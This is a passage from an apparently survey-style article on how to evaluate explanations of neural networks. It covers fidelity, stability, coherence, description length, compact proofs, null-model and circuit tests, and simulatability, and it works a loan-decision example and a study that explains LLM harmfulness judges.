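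Unlike many of Mahale's circuits, nearly all of these performed the task well, which may explain much of the difference between the studies. Low overlap is a reason to test whether two circuits behave differently, but it doesn't establish that they do.

Sometimes a model needs several explanations. Wu and colleagues looked for circuits that GPT-2 uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. In one case, using a circuit from one sentence to encourage a plural verb in another made the model more likely to choose a singular verb. A single circuit averaged over all the templates could look stable and still hide this difference.

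Duplicate mechanisms create a similar problem. In the small network where A and B could each produce the right output, an explainer that always returned A would be perfectly stable. One that returned A on some runs and B on others would be unstable, but its results would reveal both pathways.

### Which empty explanations are stable?

The explanation "always deny" is perfectly stable under changes to inputs, seeds and samples, as long as denial remains the model's most common decision. A copy of a fixed model and the single rule "deny if the network's score is below 0.5" never change either. Vague conclusions can also be stable. In Mahale's study, random circuits with 1,000 or more connections always led to the same statement, because they touched every component of the network.

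Stability is better at exposing a lookup table built from a sample. About 46% of the distinct cases in two bootstrap samples of the same large data set appear in both (a Jaccard index of 0.46), and new samples from a much larger population would have almost no cases in common. So the table's entries would change from run to run even if its fidelity didn't. Researchers would have to compare the entries themselves to detect this, since two tables might still give most applicants the same answers. A table that covers every possible input, as it can in modular addition, would pass the stability test because its entries would be the same in every run.

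A stability test may or may not catch a surrogate that uses the wrong feature. If two features are almost perfectly correlated, the explainer may select different ones on different samples, and the instability is a useful warning. But if the explainer always breaks ties in favour of the first column, it will make the same mistake every time. A company that always excludes race from its explanations will also get stable explanations, whether or not its model uses race.

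Shared settings can also produce agreement between feature dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every dictionary in its Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed. Another team had matched features between layers in that collection, and Paulo and Belrose think this probably depended on the shared seed.

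## What do coherence and simplicity add, and when do they mislead?

A copy of a model passes every test of fidelity and many tests of stability, but nobody can read it. Researchers add coherence and simplicity partly to exclude such explanations. Both criteria concern whether the parts of a single explanation fit together, whether they make sense and how many there are. Both can also favour explanations that people like over ones that are true.

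### Three meanings of coherence

Nauta and colleagues (2022) reviewed 361 papers in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* and distinguished internal coherence, which means that the parts of an explanation fit together, from external coherence, which means that the explanation agrees with background knowledge and beliefs. Researchers who study image concepts use "coherence" differently, to mean that the examples of a concept resemble one another.

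The simplest form of internal coherence is the absence of contradictions. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls an explanation inconsistent if it implies a logical contradiction. For rules, a natural measure of inconsistency is the share of inputs that satisfy rules for different classes. Suppose one rule approves anyone whose savings exceed the loan and another denies anyone with a missed payment. If 60 of 1,000 applicants meet both conditions, the rules conflict on 6% of applicants. GLGExplainer's rules conflicted in a similar way on some molecules.

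A conflict between rules is a fault because the explanation then makes no definite prediction. But the bank can easily remove conflicts without learning anything about the model, by numbering the rules and applying only the first that fits each applicant. "Always deny" is also consistent, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi count a complete trace of a network's calculations as consistent too.

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) studied coherence between examples. Its explainer, ACE, cuts pictures of one class into segments, groups the segments that produce similar activations in the network and discards outliers. Each remaining group is a concept, such as a car wheel. The researchers showed 30 people sets of six images and asked which one didn't belong. Participants averaged 14.9 correct answers out of 15 for ACE's concepts and 14.6 for hand-labelled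 concepts, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing.

People agreed less about what the concepts were. When Ghorbani and colleagues asked for a one-word description, only 56% of participants on average gave the most common word or a synonym. A high score on the odd-one-out test also doesn't show that the network uses a concept, since the hand-labelled concepts scored 97% even though they came from a labelled data set rather than from the network.

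Researchers usually measure external coherence by comparing an explanation with one that an expert would expect. *EXCODER* (2026), a paper on time-series classifiers, instead measures coherence by how much different explainers agree. Such agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because explainers can share a fault. For example, the attack that fools both LIME and SHAP could make them agree on the wrong features.

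External coherence is also widely used. Of the 312 papers in Nauta and colleagues' review that introduced an explainer, a third offered only selected examples as evidence. Those that measured something most often measured coherence and output-completeness, the review's category for fidelity. Researchers can score well on both without knowing how the model works.

### Complete concepts that make no sense

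Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, combined a form of fidelity with a term for coherence. Their completeness score is the share of a model's above-chance accuracy that a set of concepts can recover. They calculate it as follows:

1. Choose a layer of the network and represent each concept as a direction in that layer's activations.
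2. For each part of an image, record how closely its activation matches each concept, and set weak matches to zero.
3. Train a small network to reconstruct the activations from these numbers.
4. Feed the reconstruction into the original network's remaining layers and measure accuracy against the true labels.

Because the last step uses the model's own layers, the score depends on the model more closely than it would with a new classifier. But meaningless concepts can still score well. If a layer's activations have 512 dimensions, almost any 512 random directions are enough to reconstruct them, apart from what step 2 discards. Completeness could be close to 1 even if no reader could say what any direction meant. Subhash and colleagues add that the score detects only missing concepts, so irrelevant extra ones don't lower it.

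Yeh and colleagues therefore search for concepts that do well on completeness plus

λ₁ × (average similarity between each concept and its K closest image parts) − λ₂ × (average similarity between different concepts).

The first term rewards a concept for having a group of examples close to it, and the second discourages duplicate concepts. Both use similarity in the network's activations as a stand-in for what people would find similar.

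They tested the method on artificial images containing up to 15 kinds of shape, only five of which determined the labels. Each explainer returned five concepts. For each method, eight participants looked at the closest examples of each concept and named the shape those examples had in common.

| Method | Relevant shapes identified (of 5) | Answers that matched the most common answer (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
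| ACE | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Clustering (k-means) | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Principal component analysis | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Yeh and colleagues' method | 5.0 | 5.0 |

People largely agreed on what ACE's concepts showed, but those concepts covered only three of the five shapes that mattered. Coherence alone would have done little to reveal the gap. When the researchers removed completeness from their own objective and kept the coherence terms, completeness fell sharply. The study was small and the shapes were unusually easy to name, but it supports using coherence and completeness together.

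### Counting parts and counting bits

Subhash and colleagues define complexity as the mental effort needed to understand an explanation, but find that the formulas in use mostly measure size, such as the number of rules or the number of nonzero coefficients in a linear model. A linear model with few nonzero coefficients is called sparse.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such counts parsimony and point out that a complicated part adds no more to the count than a simple one. "Deny if the network's score is below 0.5" is one rule with one condition, but computing the score requires the whole network. Description length avoids this problem by counting the bits needed to write down the explanation. A third measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that could generate the explanation.

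Description length can also combine simplicity with fidelity. Return to the invented bank whose network denied 950 applicants and approved 50. Imagine that a reader has all 1,000 application forms and needs to reconstruct the network's decisions. The total cost of an explanation is then

bits to state the explanation + bits to correct its errors.

Suppose the network has ten million weights of 16 bits each, and the three rules take about 50 bits to state. "Always deny" takes one bit, but the reader also needs to know which 50 of the 1,000 applicants are exceptions. Picking out the right set from the C(1000, 50) possible ones takes log₂ C(1000, 50), or about 282 bits. The rules wrongly approve 65 of the 110 applicants they approve and wrongly deny 5 of the other 890. Correcting these errors takes log₂ C(110, 65) + log₂ C(890, 5), or about 146 bits. These figures leave out the few bits needed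 to give the number of errors.

| Explanation | Bits to state it | Bits to correct it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the network | 160,000,000 | 0 | 160,000,000 |
| Lookup table | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| "Always deny" | 1 | 282 | 283 |
| Three rules | 50 | 146 | 196 |

The rules ranked last on fidelity alone but rank first here, because the lookup table is penalized for every decision it stores and "always deny" for every approval it misses.

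This ranking depends on the amount of data. Each additional applicant of the same kind would add about 0.15 bits of corrections to the rules, while the copy's length would stay fixed. After roughly a billion applicants, the copy would become the shortest explanation, counting corrections. To exclude copies regardless of the amount of data, researchers still need a fixed limit on length. The ranking also depends on the language used to write the explanations, since the rule about the network's score is short only if rules can refer to the network.

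Description length can also improve on sparsity as a criterion for feature dictionaries. Suppose a network represents 100 colours and 100 shapes separately. A dictionary of colours and shapes needs 200 entries, with two active for each object. A dictionary of combinations such as "red square" needs 10,000 entries, with only one active, so a sparsity penalty tends to favour it. But identifying one colour and one shape takes 2 × log₂ 100, or about 13.3 bits, the same as identifying one of 10,000 combinations. The larger dictionary therefore doesn't shorten the description, and makes it longer if the dictionary itself is counted. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that switching from sparsity to description length prevented unwanted splitting of features and gave researchers a principled way to choose a dictionary's size. They add that it is still unclear how to ensure that the features affect the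 model's behaviour.

### Explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat simplicity as one of several explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They were responding to cases like one in which two teams studied networks trained on the same mathematical task and proposed incompatible mechanisms, both apparently valid. Their list draws on four traditions in the philosophy of science. Besides accuracy, simplicity and consistency, it includes:

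- **Precision:** the explanation makes narrow predictions that could easily turn out wrong.
- **Unification:** it connects observations that seemed unrelated.
- **Fruitfulness:** it predicts data that were not available when researchers devised it.
- **Lawfulness:** it appeals to general principles about neural networks.
- **Being hard to vary:** no small change would improve it.

They define the last of these with a formula. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit increases

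log(probability of the observed data if E is true) − complexity of E.

Measured in bits, this is roughly the total from the loan example with its sign reversed. Another condition that takes 12 bits to state is worth adding only if it saves more than 12 bits of corrections. The test covers only small edits, so two quite different sets of rules could both pass.

The framework does identify a copy of the network as a poor explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply it to the full trace of a network's calculations, which does well on accuracy, precision and consistency. The trace fails on the three virtues they consider most important: simplicity, because it compresses nothing; fruitfulness, because it offers no new predictions; and being hard to vary, because small changes to single weights usually make no difference.

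It is less clear that all the virtues lead to truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mostly cite philosophers for this claim rather than testing it on networks whose workings are known. They also mention research on conspiracy theories, which often do well on unification because they connect many odd facts in one story. Their lack of simplicity is what counts against them, yet Ayonrinde and Jaburi say the right way to measure simplicity for neural networks is an open question.

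### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, judge an explanation by how well it helps prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. A good explanation should allow a short proof of a bound close to the real accuracy.

The researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Average accuracy was 99.92%. They found that the networks give larger numbers more attention, multiplying it by about 3.4 for each increase of one, and then copy the number with the most attention.

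They turned this account into proofs by using it to simplify the calculation. Wherever the account left something out, they assumed the worst case. For example, if a part of the network seemed unimportant, they gave it whichever possible value would do the most damage. They counted an input as correct only if the network would still give the right answer.

| What the proof uses | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
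|---|---|---|
| No explanation: run the network on every input | 141 trillion (2⁴⁷) | 99.92% |
| The network's division into three pathways, and the finding that order barely matters | 34 million (2²⁵) | 95.3% |
| The full account of attention and copying | 2 million (2²¹) | 70.2% |

Listing every answer, as a lookup table does, gives an exact figure but requires the longest proof. An empty proof takes no work but guarantees nothing. A surrogate that matches the network's outputs through a different mechanism doesn't help either, because the proof has to hold for the network's actual weights.

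Gross and colleagues also found that more accurate explanations gave better guarantees. Some proofs treated attention as depending only on the size of each number. The more accurate this simplification was for a network, the higher the accuracy the proof guaranteed, even among proofs of the same length. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, the accuracy of the simplification accounted for 41% of the variation in guaranteed accuracy.

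Much of the score also depends on the mathematics of the proof. Two proofs that simplified the same pathway with about the same number of operations, but bounded the leftover error differently, guaranteed 63.3% and 0.0003%. Small errors can also add up quickly if a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst way. When the researchers simplified each part of the attention calculation separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became worthless. A poor guarantee therefore doesn't show that an explanation is false. The networks had only one layer, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi wrote in 2025 that nobody yet knew how to get useful guarantees for much larger models.

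### Simple, familiar and false

Description length and compact proofs both penalize errors, but people's judgements often don't, because people usually can't see the errors. In the bail study, participants trusted rules that mentioned sensible features, although the model used race and gender instead. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* describes how a machine could learn to produce such explanations. A text generator trained on human-written explanations learns what a good explanation sounds like, but its text may not match the model's reasoning. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

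Testing explanations on people doesn't necessarily help. Nauta and colleagues cite researchers who argue that user studies favour simple explanations that match people's expectations, even when other explanations reflect the network better. *Unifying VXAI* reports that ratings of the same explanation vary with the task and participants' cultural backgrounds.

Some evidence does link plausibility to faithfulness. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) compared language models that explained their own answers and found that models with more plausible explanations also tended to have more faithful ones. But the sample was small, and another language model rated plausibility. Larger models also gave better explanations, so size may account for much of the link. A comparison between models also doesn't show that the more plausible of two explanations of the same model is more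 likely to be true.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested what happens when developers deliberately make explanations more plausible. In explanation-guided learning, developers train a model to give correct answers and to base them on evidence that people have marked as relevant. The researchers pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and planted shortcuts, such as a coloured square that usually matched the type of clothing. The explanations were heatmaps of single images, so they were local rather than global.

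Some training methods rewarded the model when its heatmaps highlighted the clothing. They increased the share of the heatmap on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but increased accuracy on images with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Training the model on images with the background removed increased accuracy by up to 4.8 points, with smaller gains in plausibility.

Fidelity improved less reliably than plausibility. For heatmaps, Dembinsky and colleagues measured it by altering parts of an image and checking whether the parts ranked most important had the most effect on the model. In one case, the coloured square matched the clothing in 95% of training images. A combination of the methods made the model more accurate without the shortcut and shifted its heatmaps towards the clothing, yet fidelity fell. They suggest that the heatmaps had changed more than the model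 had. Before this training, heatmaps could have high fidelity because they highlighted the square, which the model was using. The images were artificial, so the size of these effects may differ in practice.

### When the model itself is strange

As the coloured square shows, a true explanation can look wrong because the model is doing something odd. Ghorbani and colleagues found that when a network recognised basketball pictures, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Jerseys appeared in 48 of the 50 training images they checked. An explainer biased towards familiar answers might have reported the ball and hidden a weakness that developers would want to know about.

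An odd explanation may also be wrong. *Unifying VXAI* notes that people can't tell from the explanation alone whether the explainer or the model is at fault. Surprise is therefore a reason to investigate further, for instance by showing the network basketball pictures without jerseys, rather than to lower the explanation's score.

A concept that people struggle to recognise can still affect a model. Yeh and colleagues explained a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative with four concepts, whose completeness was 0.97. In the 500 phrases closest to one negative concept, "worst" appeared 168 times. For one positive concept, the most frequent words, "movies" and "like", appeared only 19 and 18 times. Yet when the researchers added phrases from this vaguer concept to reviews, the model's average score rose from 0.516 to 0.594, so the concept did affect the model. They warn that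 if a complete set of concepts doesn't make sense to people, the model may be using concepts that are hard to explain.

A model can also be complicated in one language and simple in another. Suppose a network takes 20 yes-or-no answers as input and returns 1 if the number of yeses is odd and 0 otherwise. A decision tree needs 2²⁰ leaves, about a million, to match it exactly. If the answers are independent and equally likely to be yes or no, any rule that ignores one of them will agree with the network only half the time. Although one sentence describes the network completely, a researcher who allowed only small trees would conclude that it had no simple explanation.

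## How can an evaluation be designed so that empty explanations fail?

An empty explanation can satisfy any one of the criteria discussed so far. A copy of the model has perfect fidelity, a constant answer is short and stable, and rules that mention only sensible features can persuade people who would reject the model itself. An evaluation can catch these explanations if it includes tests that an explainer can't pass without finding meaningful structure in the model.

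### Comparison with a null model

A null model is a system known to lack the structure that an explanation is supposed to describe. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns comparison with null models into a statistical test:

1. Run the explainer on the real model and score the explanation, for example by its fidelity.
2. Make B null models, for example by replacing the model's weights with random ones.
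3. Run the same explainer on each null model and score the results in the same way.
4. Calculate p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

If the real model has no more of the relevant structure than the null models, p will be 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. With 20 null models, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual 5% threshold. Researchers who test many parts of a model need more null models. For 12 layers, a standard correction divides the threshold by 12, which requires at least 239 null models.

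The paper applied the test to probes. In BERT, an older language model, probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing at every layer. But they didn't do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 versions of BERT with random weights. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. Like the autoencoders trained on random networks, the probes could recover information that was already in the input words.

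The choice of null model determines what the test can show. In another experiment, probes on a small Pythia model predicted the locations of places from their names. The null models kept the trained embeddings and randomised everything after them. A fully random network could not have separated what the later layers contributed from what the embeddings already contained. The embeddings alone gave an R-squared of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, so they added something to the embeddings.

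A low p shows only that a margin exists, so researchers should also report its size.

Surrogates need a different null model. A network with random weights still maps inputs to outputs in a regular way, and a short rule set might describe it correctly. It is better to shuffle the model's decisions among the inputs, because no rule can then predict them better than chance. The score must also correct for chance. In the loan example, an explainer given shuffled decisions could return "always deny" and match 95% of them, which is a higher share than the three rules match in the real decisions. With Cohen's kappa, rules fitted to shuffled decisions should score about 0 on new applicants, so the three rules would score clearly higher if they kept their kappa of about 0.53.

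*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends that researchers state which behaviour and inputs they are explaining, which questions the explanation should answer and how they measure errors. If several explanations fit equally well, they should report all of them. They should also say how much the result varies between samples, seeds and analysis choices, and whether their claim is about prediction or causes. Researchers can still choose a task that favours their own explanation, but readers can see that choice. The paper exempts exploratory work, which generates hypotheses rather than testing them.

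### Tests for circuits

For circuits, researchers can compare a candidate with random circuits from the same network. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, did this after applying three stricter tests:

- **Equivalence:** The circuit and the whole model should each do better than the other on about half the inputs, within ten percentage points.
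- **Independence:** With the circuit disabled, the rest of the network's performance should be statistically unrelated to the whole model's.
- **Minimality:** Removing a connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path added to it.

They tested six published circuits. Two came from programs that researchers had compiled directly into a network's weights, so the true circuits were known.

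| Circuit's task | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | fail | pass | pass |
| Completing code documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Completing sentences with names | fail | fail | fail |
| Naming a later year | fail | fail | fail |

The four circuits found in trained networks were still far from random. The circuits for names and years had higher fidelity than most random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. But both included unnecessary connections, since Shi and colleagues could remove about half of those in the circuit for years, and about 20% of those in the one for names, with little effect on fidelity.

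Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than failing it. A circuit passes either test unless the data reveal a problem, so a small sample makes passing easier. The researchers did not measure how often the tests miss real differences. The equivalence test also counts only how often the circuit does better than the model, not by how much, so a circuit could pass by doing better on half the inputs and much worse on the rest.

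### Planted answers

Researchers can use null models to detect explainers that find structure where there is none. They can also test whether an explainer misses real structure by building a model whose workings they know and checking what the explainer recovers. Shi and colleagues used the compiled programs to check their own tests in a similar way, since a test that rejected the true circuits would have been faulty.

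Suppose a bank builds a test model with five known conditions, and an explainer returns four conditions, three of them correct. Its recall is 3/5, or 60%, and its precision is 3/4, or 75%. The evaluation needs both figures, because an explainer that listed every possible condition would have perfect recall.

*Unifying VXAI* counts 119 sources that propose testing explanations on data sets with known or hand-marked relevant features, but only 12 that propose testing them on models whose workings people can read. Tests of the first kind are weaker because the model may learn to use other features, and a true explanation would then score badly. If people marked the relevant features, the test also partly measures plausibility, and the review notes that highlighting the centre of every image can do well.

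The review found no test of either kind designed for surrogates. It suggests that this may be because it is hard to define one correct surrogate when several are equivalent. Evaluators could avoid this problem by accepting any set of rules logically equivalent to the planted one. A harder problem is that planted models are usually simpler than trained ones, so an explainer that succeeds on a planted model may still fail on the model people care about.

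### Shifted inputs

To expose a surrogate that relies on a correlated feature, evaluators need inputs on which the correlation no longer holds, such as applicants from another region or a later year. New inputs from the same distribution won't expose it. Evaluators should decide how the inputs will differ before they see the explanation, then measure its fidelity to the model on those inputs. The bracket-matching networks and the bail data from another state, both described earlier, show that fidelity can drop by a large amount.

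Changes in an explanation's accuracy are a poor substitute for changes in its fidelity. The model may also become less accurate on unfamiliar inputs, and a true explanation should then make the same new mistakes.

### Prediction and fault-finding

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do. Simulatability is how well someone given an explanation can predict the model's outputs on new inputs. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, measured it by having a language model read the explanations. Each explanation covered a single decision made by one of three programs trained to play a survival game. One mainly sought diamonds, one hoarded items, and one avoided attacking monsters. For each explanation, the language model made five predictions about how the program would act if the situation changed in a specified way. The researchers then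 made each change and ran the program to check the prediction.

When a language model wrote explanations without any tools for examining the program, 14% of the predictions were correct. With the researchers' method, which tests each claim on the program before including it, 46% were correct. The explanations scored 0.99 and 0.97 for fluency, so fluency did not reveal the difference in accuracy.

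The results were quite different on three familiar data sets, about diabetes, credit and reoffending. Here the reader predicted whether a change to the input would raise or lower the model's output, so guessing would score 0.5. Explanations written without tools scored 0.74, slightly above the researchers' method, at 0.70. A language model already associates high glucose with diabetes, so it can predict much of what a diabetes model does without an explanation. The researchers then removed the most important feature from each model and retrained it. Their method scored 0.71, while explanations written without tools fell to 0.68 in the paper's text, or 0.60 in its table.

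A test of this kind therefore needs a control group of readers who don't see the explanation:

gain = share of correct predictions with the explanation − share without it.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They based the predictions on each explanation's claims, so an explanation with a few simple claims may have faced an easier test. A fixed set of new inputs would avoid this. They also had no human readers. People and language models may differ greatly in how well they predict outputs, since a language model that can run code could run a copy of the network and predict every output.

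Evaluators can also build a fault into a model and compare how many readers find the fault with and without the explanation. The bail study was close to such a test. Its most misleading explanation would have failed the test despite high fidelity, because most of the people who saw it trusted the model.

### Three definitions, three winners

Fidelity itself needs careful specification, because researchers have defined it in ways that can disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compared three definitions for local explanations that give each feature an importance value:

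- **Infidelity:** How far the importance values are from the actual changes in the model's score when each feature is removed. Lower is better.
- **Sufficiency:** How much the score falls when only the top features remain. Lower is better.
- **Comprehensiveness:** How much the score falls when the top features are removed. Higher is better.

In a constructed example, a model has four features and gives an input a score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The last two measures use each explanation's top two features.

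| Importance values | Top two features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each definition ranks a different explanation first. The first explanation exactly predicts the effect of removing each single feature, but features 1 and 2 are almost useless without the others, so keeping only those two leaves a score of 1. The example shows that the definitions can disagree, but not how often they do.

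Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. An explanation can be judged accurate only once it is clear what it claims, and the same list of features could mean "these are enough for the decision" or "the decision depends on these". They argue that the explanation's purpose should determine which claim to test.

Shanklin and colleagues' case study is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to give the principal reasons. Official guidance accepts several ways of finding these reasons. A lender may compare the applicant with people who barely passed or with all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 20 for payment history. If people who barely passed average 35 for income and 30 for payment history, income is the larger shortfall. If all applicants average 25 and 32, payment history is. Both notices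 could be accurate, but the applicant would get different advice from each. Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, which compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. They found that the legal setting justified some of the procedure's choices but left others open.

Global explanations involve similar choices. The loan explanations ranked differently under plain fidelity and kappa, so evaluators should choose the measure and give their reasons before they see the scores.

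### Seven criteria

*Unifying VXAI* sorted metrics from 362 sources into 41 groups, then matched the groups to seven criteria. For each criterion, the last column of the table adds an empty or misleading explanation that can satisfy it.

| Criterion | What it requires | What can satisfy it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Parsimony | The explanation is short | "Always deny" |
| Plausibility | It fits human expectations | Rules listing only the features people expect |
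| Coverage | It applies to every input or output | "Always deny" |
| Fidelity | It reflects the model's true reasoning | A copy of the model |
| Continuity | Similar cases get similar explanations | "Always deny" |
| Consistency | Repeated runs give the same explanation | A copy of the model |
| Efficiency | It is quick to compute and widely applicable | "Always deny" |

"Always deny" also satisfies consistency, so it meets five of the seven criteria even though it contains no information about what separates approvals from denials. Adding criteria to fidelity therefore helps only if they reject different empty explanations.

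The review's definition of fidelity is also stricter than the usual measurements. For surrogates, it found 34 sources that proposed ways of comparing outputs, but only three that proposed comparing the reasons behind them.

### An evaluation that combines criteria

In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) measured fidelity, robustness and user understanding together. They explained two language models that judge whether text is harmful, Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard. Their method, GloVE, starts with local explanations. A language model suggests reasons for and against each verdict, and GloVE keeps those supported by the words that most influenced the judge. For example, a judge might call a question about cutting the heads off fish harmful because it mentions cutting off heads, despite the cooking context. GloVE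 then merges similar reasons into general rules of the same form.

On seven data sets, GloVE's rules agreed with Granite Guardian on 71% to 98% of texts and with LlamaGuard on 57% to 97%. Gajcin and colleagues compared GloVE with GELPE, which builds a decision tree from individual words, but not with a baseline that always gives the same answer. Such a baseline would probably do well on some of these data sets, such as SimpleSafetyTests, whose prompts are all meant to be harmful.

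GELPE's results on a data set called XSTest show why this matters. It agreed with LlamaGuard on 63% of texts, compared with 60% for GloVE, but its F1 score was 0.08, compared with GloVE's 0.66. If both GELPE figures describe the same texts, GELPE and LlamaGuard agreed that a text was harmful in fewer than 2% of cases, and nearly all their agreement was about harmless texts. The figures need some caution because a few pairs in the paper can't both be right for the same texts. An agreement of 95% allows an F1 of at most about 0.97, but the paper reports 0.99 for one data set. GloVE's agreement with Granite Guardian on another data set, OpenAIMod, was 83% in the main results and 74% in a later comparison, which suggests considerable variation between runs.

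The researchers tested robustness by paraphrasing texts, surrounding them with unrelated content or introducing errors such as missing spaces. They then measured how much the accuracy of the rules and the judge changed. The rules' accuracy never fell by more than 10 percentage points, which the researchers counted as a strength.

Robustness can be a weakness in an explanation, however. These rules were robust partly because they had stopped describing the judge, Granite Guardian. When unrelated content was added to the OpenAIMod texts, the judge's accuracy fell by 29 points while the rules' accuracy rose by 4. The two had been within about a point of each other on the full data set. If that was also true of the 100 texts in this test, the rules became about 32 points more accurate than the judge and could have agreed with it on at most 68% of the altered texts.

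The user study had 18 participants, all from the researchers' organisation. Half saw GloVE's rules and half saw GELPE's explanation, and each participant predicted the judge's verdict on ten prompts. They were right 60% of the time with GloVE and 58% with GELPE, a difference of about two predictions out of 90 per group, which was not statistically significant. No group made predictions without an explanation, so the study can't show whether either one helped. The rules' fidelity also limited how accurate participants could be by following them. On XSTest, the data set used in the study, someone who applied the rules perfectly would have matched Granite Guardian on about 74% of prompts and LlamaGuard on about 60%.

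Participants rated GloVE's rules as more useful (p = 0.04), but this was one of several ratings. Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that participants struggled to understand the rules, which a reader could not have learned from the fidelity scores alone.

### The loan example again

The table applies four of these tests to the invented loan explanations. The verdicts follow from how the explanations are built, and they assume a score that corrects for chance or class balance.

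| Explanation | Null model | Planted answer | Shifted inputs | Prediction by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the network | Rejected: reproduces shuffled decisions equally well | Rejected: names no conditions | Passes | Rejected: nobody can follow it |
| Lookup table | Rejected: reproduces shuffled decisions equally well | Rejected: names no conditions | Rejected: has no entries for new applicants | Rejected: has no entries for new applicants |
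| "Always deny" | Rejected: scores no better than chance | Rejected: names no conditions | Rejected: scores no better than chance | Rejected: adds nothing to knowing the denial rate |
| Three rules | Passes if kappa holds on new applicants | Depends on the explainer | Depends on whether the network uses the same features | Passes if predictions improve |

A more sophisticated lookup table, which gives each new applicant the decision of the most similar past applicant, would do better on real decisions than on shuffled ones and so pass the null test. It might also stay accurate under a mild shift. But it still contains no conditions, and most people couldn't search a thousand entries for the closest match.

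The three rules are the only candidate that none of the four tests rejects outright, but any of the tests could still reject them. For example, if the network relies on postcode rather than income, testing it on new applicants whose incomes differ from what their postcodes would predict should reveal this.

### Combining the results

*Unifying VXAI* reports that there is no consensus on how to combine scores. For example, evaluators could give fidelity half the weight and split the rest between stability and a use score. The use score is 0 if an explanation doesn't improve readers' predictions and 1 if it makes them perfect. The stability and use scores in this example are invented.

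| Explanation | Balanced fidelity | Stability | Use | Weighted average | At least 0.5 on each? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the network | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.750 | no |
| Three rules | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.735 | yes |

The average ranks the copy first, although no reader can use it, because its perfect fidelity and stability compensate for the zero. A harmonic mean, which some researchers prefer, gives the copy 0, but high scores can still partly compensate for a low score above zero. Scores of 1, 1 and 0.3 have a harmonic mean of about 0.56, the same as three scores of 0.56.

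Minimum thresholds prevent compensation entirely, but someone has to choose them, and the review found that few metrics have a clear standard for a good score. A threshold of 0.5 also fails a score of 0.49 and passes one of 0.51, although the two barely differ, and a company can aim just above the threshold, as the fairwashing experiments showed. Separate reporting avoids arbitrary weights and thresholds and shows readers where an explanation fails. But readers must then decide how much each failure matters, and developers can advertise whichever score looks best.

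A reasonable compromise is to set thresholds only for criteria where failure makes an explanation worthless for its purpose, and to report the other criteria separately. However high its fidelity, an explanation should fail if it does no better than an explanation of a null model, or if it is meant for people but doesn't help them predict anything. How much stability or brevity is enough depends on what the explanation is for.

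### Cost and tuning

Some of these tests need little extra computation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that researchers can shuffle labels or rotate activations without retraining the model. But they still have to run the explainer on every null model, and if the explainer is a large sparse autoencoder, they must train 20 more autoencoders for 20 null models. Checking claims also takes computation. Kim and colleagues' method used about 38,700 tokens per question, compared with 14,900 for the same system without verification.

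Studies with people cost the most. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 55% to 65% correct predictions, researchers need about 380 predictions per group, even if each prediction is independent. Detecting the two-point difference in the GloVE study would take about 9,500 per group. It therefore makes sense to run null models and shifted inputs first, and to recruit people only for explanations that pass these checks.

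Developers also come to optimise for any fixed set of tests. *Unifying VXAI* warns that surrogate-building methods often optimise the same metrics later used to evaluate them, and cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. TREPAN, for example, used fidelity to decide which branch to grow next, so its high fidelity was partly a result of its design. Developers could similarly tune an explainer to published planted models until it recovers the structure planted in them and little else.

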